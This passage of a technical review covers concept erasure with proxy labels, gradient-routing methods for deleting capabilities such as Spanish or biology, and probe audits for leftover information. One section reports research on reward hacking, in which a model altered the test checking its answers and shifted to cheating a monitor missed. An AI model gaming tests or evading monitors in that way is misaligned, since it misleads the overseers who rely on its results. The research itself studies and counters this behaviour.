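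The proof treats each correlation as the cosine of an angle. The angle between two variables is at most the sum of their angles to a third. The function f is the cosine of that sum, or zero if the sum exceeds 90 degrees. The bound also requires c to have the same sign as the correlation between Z and the direction of H that best matches X.

The bound guarantees a positive ρ₁ only when the correlations are high. If c = 1, correlations of 0.9 for both ρ₂ and ρ₃ guarantee a ρ₁ of at least 0.62, correlations of 0.8 guarantee 0.28, and correlations of 0.7 guarantee nothing. If c = 0.5 and ρ₃ = 0.9, the bound is zero unless ρ₂ exceeds 0.997.

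Even a positive bound guarantees little about the result of erasure. The proof shows that the first direction of X removed has at least this correlation with Z, so removing it takes away some information about the target, but the proof does not limit how much remains. It also assumes whitened vectors, whereas H-SAL uses the raw covariance.

### The Stack Exchange benchmark

To test H-SAL, Shao, Zhao and colleagues built a benchmark from the Stack Exchange sites Stack Overflow, Mathematics, SuperUser and English. The task is to predict whether other users found an answer helpful. An answer counts as helpful if its score is at least 2, or at least 3 on the English site. The researchers measured the gap in correct predictions between groups for five attributes: gender, country, reputation on the site, level of activity, and which of five clusters the user's display name falls into. No user appears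 in both the training and the test data. The results are averages over BERT, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

Shao, Zhao and colleagues inferred gender labels by matching users' display names against lists of baby names in England and Wales since 1996, and kept only users whose names matched unambiguously. Like race labels inferred from surnames and addresses, these labels are proxies whose errors are unlikely to be random. Many users come from other countries, and an Italian man called Andrea could easily be labeled female. The researchers use the labels only to evaluate the method, so a lower gender gap would show that the classifier treats people with typically male and typically female English names more equally.

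The matching also left few examples, with only 376 answers in the SuperUser gender test set. H-SAL lowered the gender gap there from 11.6 to 10.4 points, but resampling the test answers gave 95% intervals of about 5 to 22 points for the unedited vectors and 4 to 22 for the edited ones. On Stack Overflow, the original gender gap was only 0.3 points, so there was almost nothing to reduce. The benchmark therefore provides very little evidence about erasing gender.

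The other attributes give clearer results. On Stack Overflow, H-SAL with k = 50 reduced the country gap from 11.5 to 2.0 points, while SAL using the country labels reduced it to 3.4. The reputation gap fell from 8.6 to 0.3 points with H-SAL and to 0.2 with SAL. But on the English site, H-SAL lowered the activity gap only from 9.6 to 6.5 points, while SAL lowered it to 3.6. Removing 50 random directions usually changed the gaps by about a point or less.

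Across all sites and attributes, H-SAL lowered the accuracy of the helpfulness predictions by 1.8 points on average, compared with 0.6 for SAL. These losses matter because the original accuracy was only 54% to 71%, and guessing gets 50%. In the country test on Mathematics, H-SAL lowered accuracy from 61.0% to 57.1%, a loss of more than a third of the margin over guessing.

A classifier can have a smaller gap between groups simply because it is less accurate. On ADULT, Romanov and colleagues could eliminate the gender gap only by reducing balanced accuracy to 50%, where predictions are no better than chance for any group. Group averages can also hide unequal treatment within a group. Cheng, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2021) found in *Social Norm Bias* that, for male-dominated occupations, "fair" classifiers still favoured biographies written in ways that fit masculine norms. Shao, Zhao and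 colleagues did not train a probe on the edited vectors, so their benchmark does not show how much of each attribute can still be predicted from them.

### Why a self-description can beat a label

On the benchmark, an indirect signal seems at first to work better than the real label. H-SAL, which uses self-descriptions, had the smaller gap in 13 of the 20 combinations of site and attribute, and SAL, which uses the label, had the smaller gap in 5. Shao, Zhao and colleagues suggest that a label is a coarse summary, while a self-description contains many related cues, such as places, employers and signs of seniority.

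But H-SAL removed 50 directions in this comparison, while SAL removed one for each group in the label, or two to five. For whitened vectors, the surviving-share formula subtracts one cos²θ for each perpendicular direction removed, so each extra direction can lower the linearly explained variance in Z but never raise it. For a random direction in d dimensions, cos²θ averages 1/d. Fifty random directions would therefore remove only about 1% of the explained variance from Llama's or Mistral's 4,096-dimensional vectors, which helps explain why random removal did so little. Fifty directions even weakly related to the target can remove much more.

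Shao, Zhao and colleagues also report results for other values of k, which make it possible to separate the two explanations:

| Directions removed | H-SAL has the smaller gap | SAL has the smaller gap | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-SAL 50, SAL 2 or 5 | 13 | 5 | 2 |
| H-SAL 50, SAL 50 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| H-SAL 5, SAL 2 or 5 | 7 | 13 | 0 |

H-SAL's advantage nearly disappears when both methods remove 50 directions, but this comparison has two problems. A label for five groups identifies at most five directions, so the other 45 that SAL removes are arbitrary. The gender results also look faulty, because removing 50 directions with SAL supposedly raised task accuracy by 2.4 to 9.1 points. Excluding gender, H-SAL does better in 8 comparisons and SAL in 6, with 2 ties.

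The comparison with H-SAL at k = 5 is more informative. Both methods then remove five directions for country and display name, and H-SAL has the smaller gap in 6 of 8 cases. For reputation and activity, H-SAL has the larger gap in all 8 cases, even though it removes three more directions than SAL. So the larger k explains H-SAL's success with reputation and activity, but not with display names, where it had the smaller gap on all four sites. The display-name labels are only clusters of similar names, so a richer signal could plausibly do better. Many of the differences are too small to be reliable, especially on the English site.

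### Choosing how many directions to remove

With an ordinary label, the number of classes limits k, the number of directions to remove. A yes-or-no label identifies only one direction if the vectors are centred (with the overall average subtracted). In the word-embedding test in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, a linear classifier could still predict gender perfectly after one direction was removed, but removing two lowered its accuracy to 50.2%. This is probably because the vectors weren't centred, so the first direction mostly captured what all the words had in common and the second captured gender. Centring the vectors first avoids wasting a direction.

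Removing directions beyond the label's own can look helpful when it isn't. INLP's 35 rounds did better than a single projection on one word-association test, but *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* found a similar improvement from adding random projections after the single one. Removing additional directions should therefore count as helpful only if it works better than removing the same number of random ones from the same starting point.

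A vector such as H doesn't usefully limit k, so k has to be chosen from the data. *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* uses the smallest k for which the first singular value is more than α times the (k+1)th, but someone still has to choose α. Shao, Zhao and colleagues suggest stopping where the singular values drop sharply, but in the example they plot, for Llama on Mathematics, the values decline smoothly, with no obvious place to stop. Shuffling the self-descriptions among users and recomputing the singular values would give an upper limit on k, since directions that covary with H no more than they do after shuffling are probably noise. Directions that covary more than that may still reflect shared interests instead of the target.

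If there is no sharp drop, Shao, Zhao and colleagues recommend deciding how much task accuracy to give up and choosing k accordingly on validation data. Their results show how much this trade-off varies:

| Directions removed by H-SAL | Stack Overflow: reputation gap | Stack Overflow: task accuracy | Mathematics: country gap | Mathematics: task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.6 | 69.2% | 9.7 | 61.0% |
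| 5 | 2.1 | 67.9% | 8.4 | 58.7% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 67.8% | 7.0 | 58.3% |
| 24 | 0.7 | 67.7% | 4.1 | 57.9% |
| 50 | 0.3 | 67.5% | 4.2 | 57.1% |

Removing the first five directions causes most of the accuracy loss. On Mathematics, it lowered accuracy by 2.3 points and the country gap by only 1.3 points, as one would expect if the strongest links between profiles and answers were about mathematics. Increasing k until accuracy loss reaches a strict limit could stop the method there, before it has removed much country information, so it is better to try a range of values. Shao, Zhao and colleagues found that removing 24 directions often gave a good balance.

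Even a few hundred gold labels considerably improve the choice of k. They may be too few to fit an eraser, but they can help identify the smallest k at which the gap or a probe's accuracy stops falling, which is a sensible value to use. The final test needs separate gold labels, because trying many values of k on the same small sample will make one of them look good by chance.

Shrinking the chosen directions instead of removing them does less damage to a task classifier trained on the original vectors, so it is an option when that classifier can't be retrained. *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* warns that an attacker who knows the directions and the shrinkage factor can reverse the edit, which makes shrinking unsuitable for privacy.

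Increasing k is also a poor way to stop nonlinear probes. In the word-embedding test, nonlinear classifiers could still predict gender after SAL had removed 30 directions. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) instead trains the projection to make the distributions of the labelled classes indistinguishable. The number of directions then controls how much information the method removes, even for a yes-or-no label.

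## Removing a capability during training when only some examples are labelled

A developer who trains a model can direct what it learns from labelled examples into a chosen set of parameters, then delete those parameters. Unlabelled examples of the same kind tend to update the chosen parameters too, so missing labels do less harm than they would if the developer left the labelled examples out of training. The method removes a capability, such as predicting Spanish text, and researchers measure success by how badly the model then performs that task. A probe could probably still tell Spanish from English using the model's representations, so the method doesn't replace an eraser when the aim is to hide an attribute.

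### Why filtering needs nearly perfect labels

Filtering removes the labelled examples from the training data. It works very well with perfect labels, but the model still learns from every target example the labels miss. If b, the share of target examples that the proxy misses, is 20%, the model trains on a fifth of the target examples. Unlike LEACE, filtering has no protection against random label errors.

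Filters that catch more of the target text usually discard more useful text too. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier that finds 98% of hazardous biology documents. Only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous, and using it would discard more than 8% of the training data.

Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, tested existing methods for removing a capability after training on models with 67 million to 8 billion parameters. No method removed a capability both selectively and durably. Some models that refused direct questions could still pick out the true answer in yes-or-no form. After gradual edits to a single layer, training on eight examples restored at least half of the lost performance.

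### Gradient routing

During training, a network makes a prediction, and the gradient of its error determines how each parameter should change. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed blocking or reweighting parts of the gradient depending on the example. To remove a capability, they used three steps:

1. Expand: add new neurons to some of the network's layers.
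2. Route: train the whole network from scratch. Unlabelled text updates everything as usual. On labelled text the new neurons learn normally, while the original neurons in the same layers learn more slowly, not at all, or in reverse.
3. Ablate: delete the new neurons, then train briefly on ordinary text to repair the damage.

The first test used a model with 28 million parameters, trained on children's stories. The target was stories that mention forests, trees or woodland, which made up a fifth of the data. When every such story was labelled, filtering resisted relearning best. When some labels were missing, gradient routing raised the error on forest stories more than filtering did, even after retraining on 64 of those stories. But gradient routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

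A test on a model with 0.7 billion parameters used much narrower labels, just 20 tokens such as "virus" and "vaccine". Deleting the reserved neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. After a short repair and retraining on two virology texts, the loss was still 0.18 higher on virology and 0.03 higher on web text, a modest lasting effect. Excluding the 20 labelled tokens from the score barely changed the virology figure, so the method had removed more than the labelled words.

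### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues refined this method. Their version, selective gradient masking, reserves one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 or 4,096 hidden units in each block of the network. (Attention heads move information between words, and hidden units process it at each word.) Training then follows a different rule for each kind of data:

| Training data | During prediction | Parameters that learn |
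|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target | Whole network active | Reserved part only |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | Whole network active | Whole network |
| Confidently labelled as something else | Reserved part switched off | Everything except the reserved part |

The last rule prepares the network to work without the reserved part, which the developer sets to zero after training.

The 2024 method blocked gradients at the neurons' outputs. This changed the gradients reaching earlier layers and let labelled text update some parameters outside the reserved part. The newer method computes all the gradients normally and then discards the ones for parameters that shouldn't change.

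#### Removing Spanish with missing labels

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the capability to remove. They moved a random share of the Spanish stories into the unlabelled data. When that share was 1%, masking raised the error on Spanish almost as much as perfect filtering did. The model trained with masking had about the same error on English as the filtered model had reached after 80% of its training.

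They also measured leakage, which is the amount of Spanish an ordinary model would need to see to predict Spanish as well as the masked model, as a percentage of the unlabelled Spanish the masked model saw. Filtering has 100% leakage by definition. With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the masked model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but learned only as much as an ordinary model would from 965,000, so its leakage was 0.7%. The masked model's leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. Leakage was higher in smaller models, the smallest of which had 8 million parameters.

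Spanish is unusually easy to target, since most of its words never occur in English stories. The experiment also gave the model a large set of stories correctly labelled as English. In another test, Shilov and colleagues varied both a, the share of English stories wrongly marked as Spanish, and b. Masking removed more Spanish than filtering in most cases where labels were missing. However, a tenth of the English stories always had correct labels, and a clean set like this may not be available with a proxy label.

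#### Removing biology from Wikipedia

A second experiment used labels from a topic classifier, with no errors added artificially. The model had 254 million parameters, and the target was biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. A weak filter removed only the biology articles, while a strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The first three columns of the table show the share of an unfiltered model's training compute that would give the same performance. The last column shows how many steps of retraining restored the unfiltered model's performance on biology.

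| Method | Biology | Related sciences | General topics | Steps to relearn biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 1% | 62% | 95% | 350 |
| Weak filter | 4–5% | 93% | 110% | 325 |
| Strict filter | 4–5% | 33% | 115% | 350 |

Masking removed the most biology and kept more of the related sciences than the strict filter. The filters exceed 100% on general topics because the compute saved on biology went to other articles. A conventional unlearning method, applied after training, lost its effect in 50 steps.

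Masking had only a small advantage over filtering here. Among models that were equally good on general topics, Shilov and colleagues found that masking resisted relearning about as well as the weak filter. The biology test articles came from the same classifier, so the scores don't directly measure biology knowledge in, say, medical articles.

### Half the labels missing in a larger model

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave a model a separate removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text labelled with a subject always updated that subject's module, and sometimes the shared parameters too. Unlabelled text updated all the parameters.

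With half of the labels missing, a 400-million-parameter model with all four modules deleted was as good at those subjects as an ordinary model after 60% of its training. A model trained on filtered data was as good at them as an ordinary model after 85%. On everything else, the modular model matched an ordinary model after 96% of its training, and the filtered model matched one after 99%. Even the modular model kept a lot of ability in the deleted subjects, though much of it probably comes from general language skills that ordinary text also teaches. Roland and colleagues tested models with up to 5 billion parameters, but only with complete labels.

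### Absorption

Cloud and colleagues call the proposed explanation absorption. Labelled examples first create features in the reserved part of the network, and these features are useful for a wider range of text. They remain active on similar unlabelled examples and improve the predictions, which leaves less error to correct, so training pushes the rest of the network less to learn the same features. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out that such methods use the model's own representations to shape what it can do, whereas filtering relies on an external classifier.

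A comparison with DEMix, an older design, supports the idea that the reserved part must be active on unlabelled text. DEMix sends each kind of text through its own module, with only one module active per layer. Unlabelled forest stories therefore go through the ordinary module, and the forest module can't learn from them. In experiments by Cloud and colleagues, deleting the forest module failed to remove the capability whenever labels were missing.

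The gradients give more direct but mixed evidence. Shilov and colleagues turned off all masking in a trained model and measured the size of the gradients relative to the size of the parameters. Spanish text produced larger relative updates in the reserved part than elsewhere, and much larger updates there than English text did. But the other parameters received updates of similar size from both languages, which is hard to reconcile with the very low leakage. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size. They took these measurements on a model trained with perfect labels, so the results show where new Spanish text produces updates in a network that has already specialised, but not how a network specialises when labels are missing.

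In small exploratory experiments, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*) did not find a strong difference in gradient sizes between the reserved part of the model and the rest. They distinguish two effects that the original account of absorption combines. The reserved part might reduce the error on unlabelled examples, which would shrink every update, or it might receive a larger share of each update. Comparing gradient sizes between the two parts tests only the second effect.

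The share of the capability that the reserved part absorbs also depends on the architecture. If the reserved and ordinary parts are both unrestricted additions to the same weight matrix, every unlabelled example gives them identical gradients, so neither can absorb more than the other. Ward and colleagues found weaker separation with LoRA adapters, which come close to this case, than with separate neurons.

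### When the missed examples are of a different kind

Absorption should help most when missed examples resemble labelled ones, as when labels are missing at random. Ward and colleagues also tested labels with systematic gaps. They studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high training reward by cheating instead of doing the intended task. A monitor flags some of the cheating but consistently misses certain kinds. Their method, GRAFT, freezes a trained model and adds two sets of trainable neurons, one of which will later be deleted. Flagged responses update only that set, while unflagged responses update both.

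In one task, an 8-billion-parameter model solved arithmetic puzzles and could cheat by changing the test that checked its answer. The monitor detected only replacement tests that always passed. When Ward and colleagues penalised flagged responses, the model learned to remove one of the test's rules instead, which it did in about 26% of its responses. With GRAFT, it cheated in 1.6%, compared with 4.7% before this training. But this is weak evidence for absorption, because the model could already earn the reward through the cheating that the monitor detected, so the undetected kinds never became common enough to need absorbing.

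GRAFT also reduced cheating in six simpler tasks with a much smaller model, including some where undetected cheating continued throughout training. One task rewarded the model for adding words such as "indeed" and "actually" to its answers to addition problems. The monitor caught answers containing "indeed" and missed those with only the other words. When Ward and colleagues swapped which group the monitor caught, the model trained with GRAFT cheated about 60% of the time. The answers the monitor could now catch had made up only about a fifth of the cheating before training, so it initially had few examples to flag.

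Random gaps in the labels were less harmful. In separate runs, GRAFT often reduced cheating substantially even when the monitor flagged only a random 10% of the cases it could detect. Ward and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model on recorded coding sessions, half of which involved cheating, and labelled a random fifth of the cheating sessions. When they later told the model to cheat, it cheated on none of 99 tasks, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30%. This result comes from a single training run, and the methods differed much less when the models were not told to cheat.

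All these monitors flagged only genuine cheating. None of the experiments used a proxy that systematically marks another concept, so the likely effect of such a proxy must be inferred. Suppose a developer wants to remove virology but labels every document from a scientific journal. The reserved part would also learn from chemistry articles, and deleting it could remove any chemistry that the model saw only in journals. Virology discussed on web forums would have no label. Whether the reserved part absorbed it would depend on whether it had specialised in virology or in academic writing, and the labels do not favour virology.

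Absorption can also extend beyond the labelled concept. In a small experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one coordinate of a model's representations, and that coordinate also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Florida. This is useful if the developer wants to remove all US states, but it is proxy-specific erasure if the target is California alone.

False positives are therefore a particular concern. Gradient routing can work with many labels missing, but the examples it marks need to be marked correctly. A forum experiment, *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?*, used directions in a model's activations to decide which examples to route, but these directions weren't precise enough. A developer with an uncertain proxy could label only the most confident cases, but a strict confidence threshold can make systematic errors worse, as it did with the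 race labels for mortgage applicants.

### The costs of deciding in advance

Selective gradient masking requires control over training, so someone who has only a finished model can't use it. The developer must also choose the target and obtain labels before training starts. If the proxy turns out to be wrong, the developer can't correct the reserved part without more training, but can refit LEACE with better labels without training the model further.

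Training has become considerably more compute-efficient. In the Wikipedia experiment, the 2024 version of gradient routing finished training at about the level the weakly filtered model had reached after 20% of its training. With selective gradient masking, the loss in performance on general topics was equivalent to losing 5–6% of training compute. Roland and colleagues warn that using their modules in production would still take significant engineering effort, and that later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, might weaken the separation.

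Keeping a version of the model with the capability is difficult. Before deletion, the main Wikipedia model was only as good at biology as an ordinary model after 15% of its training. Much of the apparent removal therefore came from the model never learning biology well. Looser masking and a larger reserved part raised this figure to 70%, but they also raised the figure after deletion from 1% to 12%.

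Developers might be able to postpone the decision. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies selective gradient masking to models that already contain hazardous knowledge. These models are built from many modules called "experts", only a few of which process each word. Further training moves the hazardous knowledge into experts that the developer can remove. However, the shared parameters stay frozen during this training, so any hazardous knowledge stored in them would remain.

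## Checking what can still be read and what was lost

After erasing a concept, we need to check whether a probe can still predict it and what else the edit removed. If we run these checks with the same proxy labels we used for the erasure, errors in the labels can spoil both the edit and the test.

### The order of an audit

A sensible order is:

1. Split the data before fitting anything, keeping all of one person's texts or images in the same part. Fit the eraser on one part, train probes on the edited vectors of another, and test them on a third.
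2. Train linear and nonlinear probes to predict the target, with gold labels if possible.
3. Score the probes on gold labels in the test part, and compare them with probes trained on shuffled labels.
4. Repeat the test within each class of the task label W.
5. Refit the task classifier on the edited vectors and see how much worse it does. Do the same for any feature that the proxy's errors seem to follow.
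6. If a model will run on the edited activations, compare its behaviour with the effect of random edits, and test it on unrelated tasks.

The simplest check, training a linear probe for L on the data used to fit the eraser, is uninformative after LEACE. The labelled classes have equal averages on that data, so the best linear probe gives every example the same score and its AUC is exactly 0.5. He and colleagues erased attributes such as smiling from four image models' representations of celebrity photographs. Linear probes for the erased attributes always had an AUC of 0.5 on the fitting data. But on photographs of other people, the average AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.55 for linear probes and from 0.86 to 0.90 for small neural networks, depending on the image model.

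A single neural network may also be too weak to detect what remains. *10 Years of Fair Representations* (Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, 2024) tested eight methods on six datasets, using software that searches through many types of classifier and settings to predict sensitive attributes from representations meant to hide them. When a method added randomness or rounded the representation to a few values, the search did little better than guessing once the fairness penalty was high. With most of the other methods, including adversarial training, it often did well above chance. On the COMPAS criminal records, an adversarially trained classifier made fair decisions, but its representation still revealed the sensitive attribute.

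Cerrato and colleagues also prove that if each layer of a network maps different inputs to different outputs, the network can't destroy information, only make it harder to extract. The proof doesn't cover projections such as LEACE, which map many vectors to the same point, or networks whose units output zero for all negative inputs, though they found leakage in those networks too.

### How a proxy hides leakage

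Suppose the label errors are random and we score a probe against L instead of Z. The AUC compares a random example labelled 1 with a random example labelled 0. Write q₁ for P(Z=1|L=1) and q₀ for P(Z=1|L=0). There are three possibilities:

- With probability q₁(1−q₀), the pair is what the labels say it is, and the probe ranks it correctly as often as its true AUC implies.
- With probability (1−q₁)q₀, both labels are wrong, and the probe's success rate is one minus the true AUC.
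- Otherwise both examples have the same true class, and the success rate is 0.5.

Adding these up gives

AUC against L − 0.5 = (q₁ − q₀) × (AUC against Z − 0.5).

With balanced classes and 20% of labels flipped, q₁ is 0.8 and q₀ is 0.2, so a true AUC of 0.70 appears as 0.62. The formula is a special case of a result in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019).

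Unlike r, the multiplier q₁ − q₀ depends on how common the target is. If 5% of examples have the target and 10% of labels in each class are wrong, r is 0.8 but the multiplier is only 0.32. A true AUC of 0.70 then appears as 0.56. Most of the examples labelled 1 are false positives, so the probe's task is mostly to separate one group of negatives from another.

Anyone who knows the flip rates can reverse the calculation. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private AUC Computation in Vertical Federated Learning*, do this for companies that flip their labels for privacy before sharing them. The share of examples with the target is (P(L=1) − a)/r, which gives q₁ and q₀. Dividing the observed AUC's distance from 0.5 by q₁ − q₀ then gives the true distance. The division removes a small bias but magnifies the sampling error, which widens the margin of uncertainty.

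The correction fails when the proxy's errors depend on the features. In the earlier deception example, the proxy marks all false statements, and a perfect eraser removes falsehood but keeps information about whether the speaker knows the truth. The AUC against the proxy is exactly 0.5, so multiplying its distance from 0.5 still gives zero. But the AUC against deception is 0.83, because all the deceptive statements come from speakers who know the truth, compared with a third of the others. The probe therefore ranks two-thirds of the pairs of deceptive and other statements correctly and ties on the rest.

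Milder kinds of dependence can bias the correction in the other direction. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) considers labels that are wrong more often for borderline cases, a plausible pattern for human annotators. A good probe gives those cases middling scores, so the errors lower its AUC less than random errors would. Correcting for them as if they were random would overstate the leakage.

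Training the probe also requires gold labels, as scoring it does. If nothing in the edited vectors predicts the proxy label L, a probe trained on L learns only noise, and it will score near chance on gold labels however much of the target remains. Training on proxy labels is reasonable only if their errors are random. Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove that, in that case, the scorer with the best AUC is the same for noisy and clean labels. They recommend training with a symmetric loss, for which the losses for a score and its negative always add up to the same number. Common losses such as the logistic loss lack this property and may lead to a different scorer.

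### How many gold labels are enough

We can calculate the size of the test set from a standard approximation for the variance of an AUC, given in *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance*. With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, the variance for a true AUC of θ is V(θ)/n, where n is the number in each class and

V(θ) = θ/(2−θ) + 2θ²/(1+θ) − 2θ².

To detect a difference from 0.5 at the usual 5% significance level with 80% power, the number needed in each class is

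n = [(1.96·√V(0.5) + 0.84·√V(θ)) / (θ − 0.5)]².

*Comparison of methods to handle missing values in a continuous index test* uses a formula of the same form to test an AUC against a minimum value. For θ = 0.55, V(0.5) is 0.1667 and V(0.55) is 0.1646, so n is about 521 and the total is about 1,050. The table gives the totals for other leaks and for testing with proxy labels when 20% of them are wrong at random.

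| True AUC of the probe | Gold test examples | Proxy-labelled test examples, 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 6,500 | 18,200 |
| 0.55 | 1,050 | 2,900 |
| 0.60 | 260 | 720 |

Extra negative examples help only up to a point. With ten negatives for each positive, detecting an AUC of 0.55 still takes roughly 290 positives, and it would take about 260 even with unlimited negatives.

Training the probe can take more gold labels than testing it. Suppose the two classes are normally distributed and differ only in their averages, and an ideal linear probe on 768-dimensional vectors would have an AUC of 0.70. A probe that estimates the difference in averages from 340 balanced training examples would reach only about 0.55, because its estimate would contain too much noise from the other directions. If the ideal AUC were 0.60, reaching 0.55 would take about 7,800 training examples. So an audit with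 1,000 gold test examples and a few hundred for training could easily miss a substantial leak.

Cross-validation makes better use of scarce gold labels. With five folds, each example helps train four probes and tests the fifth. Reducing the vectors to their main directions of variation before training also means the probe needs fewer examples, but it will miss anything encoded outside those directions.

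A probe AUC that isn't significantly above 0.5 doesn't show that the leak is small. In *Ready to ROC?*, Riesthuis, Otgaar and Bücken (2025) recommend deciding in advance on the smallest effect that would matter, then testing whether the true effect is below it. They warn against general benchmarks for a good AUC because what matters depends on the consequences in each case. If the smallest leak that matters is an AUC of 0.55 and the probe's true AUC is 0.5, about 820 balanced gold examples would give an 80% chance of putting the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit below 0.55. Even then, the test would rule out only leaks that this probe could find.

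### Measuring what the task lost

A task classifier trained on the original vectors may do badly on edited ones even if the information it needs is still there. To find out what the edited vectors have lost, we have to refit the classifier on them. Testing the old classifier instead shows how the existing system will perform if nobody retrains it.

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) introduced SPLINCE, a variant of LEACE, in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*. SPLINCE removes the representation's covariance with the concept and keeps its covariance with the task label, Cov(X,W), unchanged. Both conditions can be met unless the concept and the task lie along the same direction. SPLINCE chooses the edit that meets them with the smallest mean squared change.

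But they also prove that SPLINCE and LEACE lead to identical predictions if someone refits a linear classifier without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). Both methods collapse the same direction, along which the vectors covary with the concept, and differ only in where they put the collapsed vectors. An invertible linear map takes one set of edited vectors to the other, so the refitted classifier can absorb that map into its weights.

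The same theorem implies that SPLINCE can't repair the damage from a bad proxy label. With L in place of Z, SPLINCE collapses the direction of Cov(X,L), just as LEACE does. A new unregularised linear probe would recover exactly as much about the target after either edit. The same holds for a feature such as dialect, even if SPLINCE had used dialect as the task label to preserve.

SPLINCE can help when the classifier is regularised or frozen. In tests on the biographies, Holstege and colleagues predicted whether someone was a professor and varied how strongly being a professor was linked to gender. When the link was strong and the classifier was regularised, SPLINCE was more accurate than LEACE, both overall and for the combination of gender and job with the lowest accuracy.

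They also edited the last layer of frozen Llama models that had to continue sentences such as "the plumber wanted that". They measured how much the odds of "he" over "she" depended on stereotypes about a job and on factual gender, as in "waitress". For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, a one-unit increase in the stereotype score originally multiplied the odds by 3.6. After LEACE or SPLINCE, the factor was about 0.8, close to 1, which would mean no effect. The factor for factual gender was 15.7 originally, 12.1 after LEACE and 24.3 after SPLINCE. SPLINCE therefore made the model rely on factual gender more than before the edit, which shows that behaviour can change even when a covariance is kept constant. SPLINCE also sometimes fails in a model's middle layers, where it can distort the vectors considerably.

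### Leakage among people with the same diagnosis

Removing a concept from the whole population can leave it readable within each class of the task. He and colleagues studied this with 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task W was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept Z was the presence of a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. A collapsed lung appears in 88% of the images that show a tube, compared with 11% of those that don't.

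They prove that no linear eraser can hide the tube both across the whole dataset and within each diagnosis while keeping a linear signal of the diagnosis. Let Δ be P(W=1|Z=1) − P(W=1|Z=0), which is 0.77 here. Take any linear score computed from the edited vectors, and suppose its average depends only on the diagnosis, so that it gives away nothing about the tube among people with the same diagnosis. Call the average g₁ for images with a collapsed lung and g₀ for the rest. The average for images in tube group z is then

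g₀ + P(W=1|Z=z)·(g₁ − g₀),

and the averages of the two tube groups differ by Δ·(g₁ − g₀). Linear guardedness across the whole dataset requires this difference to be zero. If Δ isn't zero, g₁ must equal g₀, and the score's average is the same with or without a collapsed lung.

For example, a score that averages 1 for images with a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise would average 0.88 for images with a tube and 0.11 for the rest. An eraser could make these two averages equal by subtracting 0.77 from the score of every image with a tube. An image with both a collapsed lung and a tube would then score 0.23 on average, close to the 0 for an image with neither. The diagnosis would be harder to read from the score, and among images with the same diagnosis, a low score would indicate a tube.

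The conflict also applies to nonlinear erasers. When W and Z are related and the edited vectors are fully independent of Z, any score that still carries information about W must also carry information about Z once W is known. Global erasure can leave this leakage even when W and Z are unrelated. Suppose W and Z are independent fair coin flips and the edited representation records only whether they match. The representation is independent of Z, but anyone who also knows W can work out Z exactly.

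#### Two audits that passed

He and colleagues applied LEACE to representations from RAD-DINO, a model for chest X-rays, and ran two common audits. The first, the linear probe on the fitting data, necessarily scored 0.5. The second compared an attacker who sees the edited vectors with someone who knows only the diagnosis. Guessing the tube from the diagnosis alone gives an AUC of 0.5 + Δ/2, or 0.886. The attacker's AUC was 0.804, so the edited vectors seemed to reveal nothing beyond the diagnosis.

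They then gave the attacker the diagnosis as well and compared only images with the same diagnosis. The AUC was 0.771 (95% interval 0.744 to 0.797), while attackers trained on shuffled labels stayed below 0.578 in 97.5% of cases. Both audits had passed vectors from which an attacker could still read treatment history. The comparison with the diagnosis failed because an AUC for the whole dataset mixes pairs of images that share a diagnosis with pairs that don't. LEACE had made it harder to rank images with different diagnoses, which hid how well the attacker could rank images with the same one.

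| AUC | Unedited | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, all images | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, within diagnosis groups | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Diagnosis, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Diagnosis, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

LEACE also reduced the linear diagnosis probe's performance much more than the neural network's, so most of the diagnostic information was still in the vectors. About 73% of the linear probe's drop came from comparing images that differed in both diagnosis and tube group, as the proof suggests. After LEACE, the linear probe had more difficulty detecting treated collapsed lungs than untreated ones.

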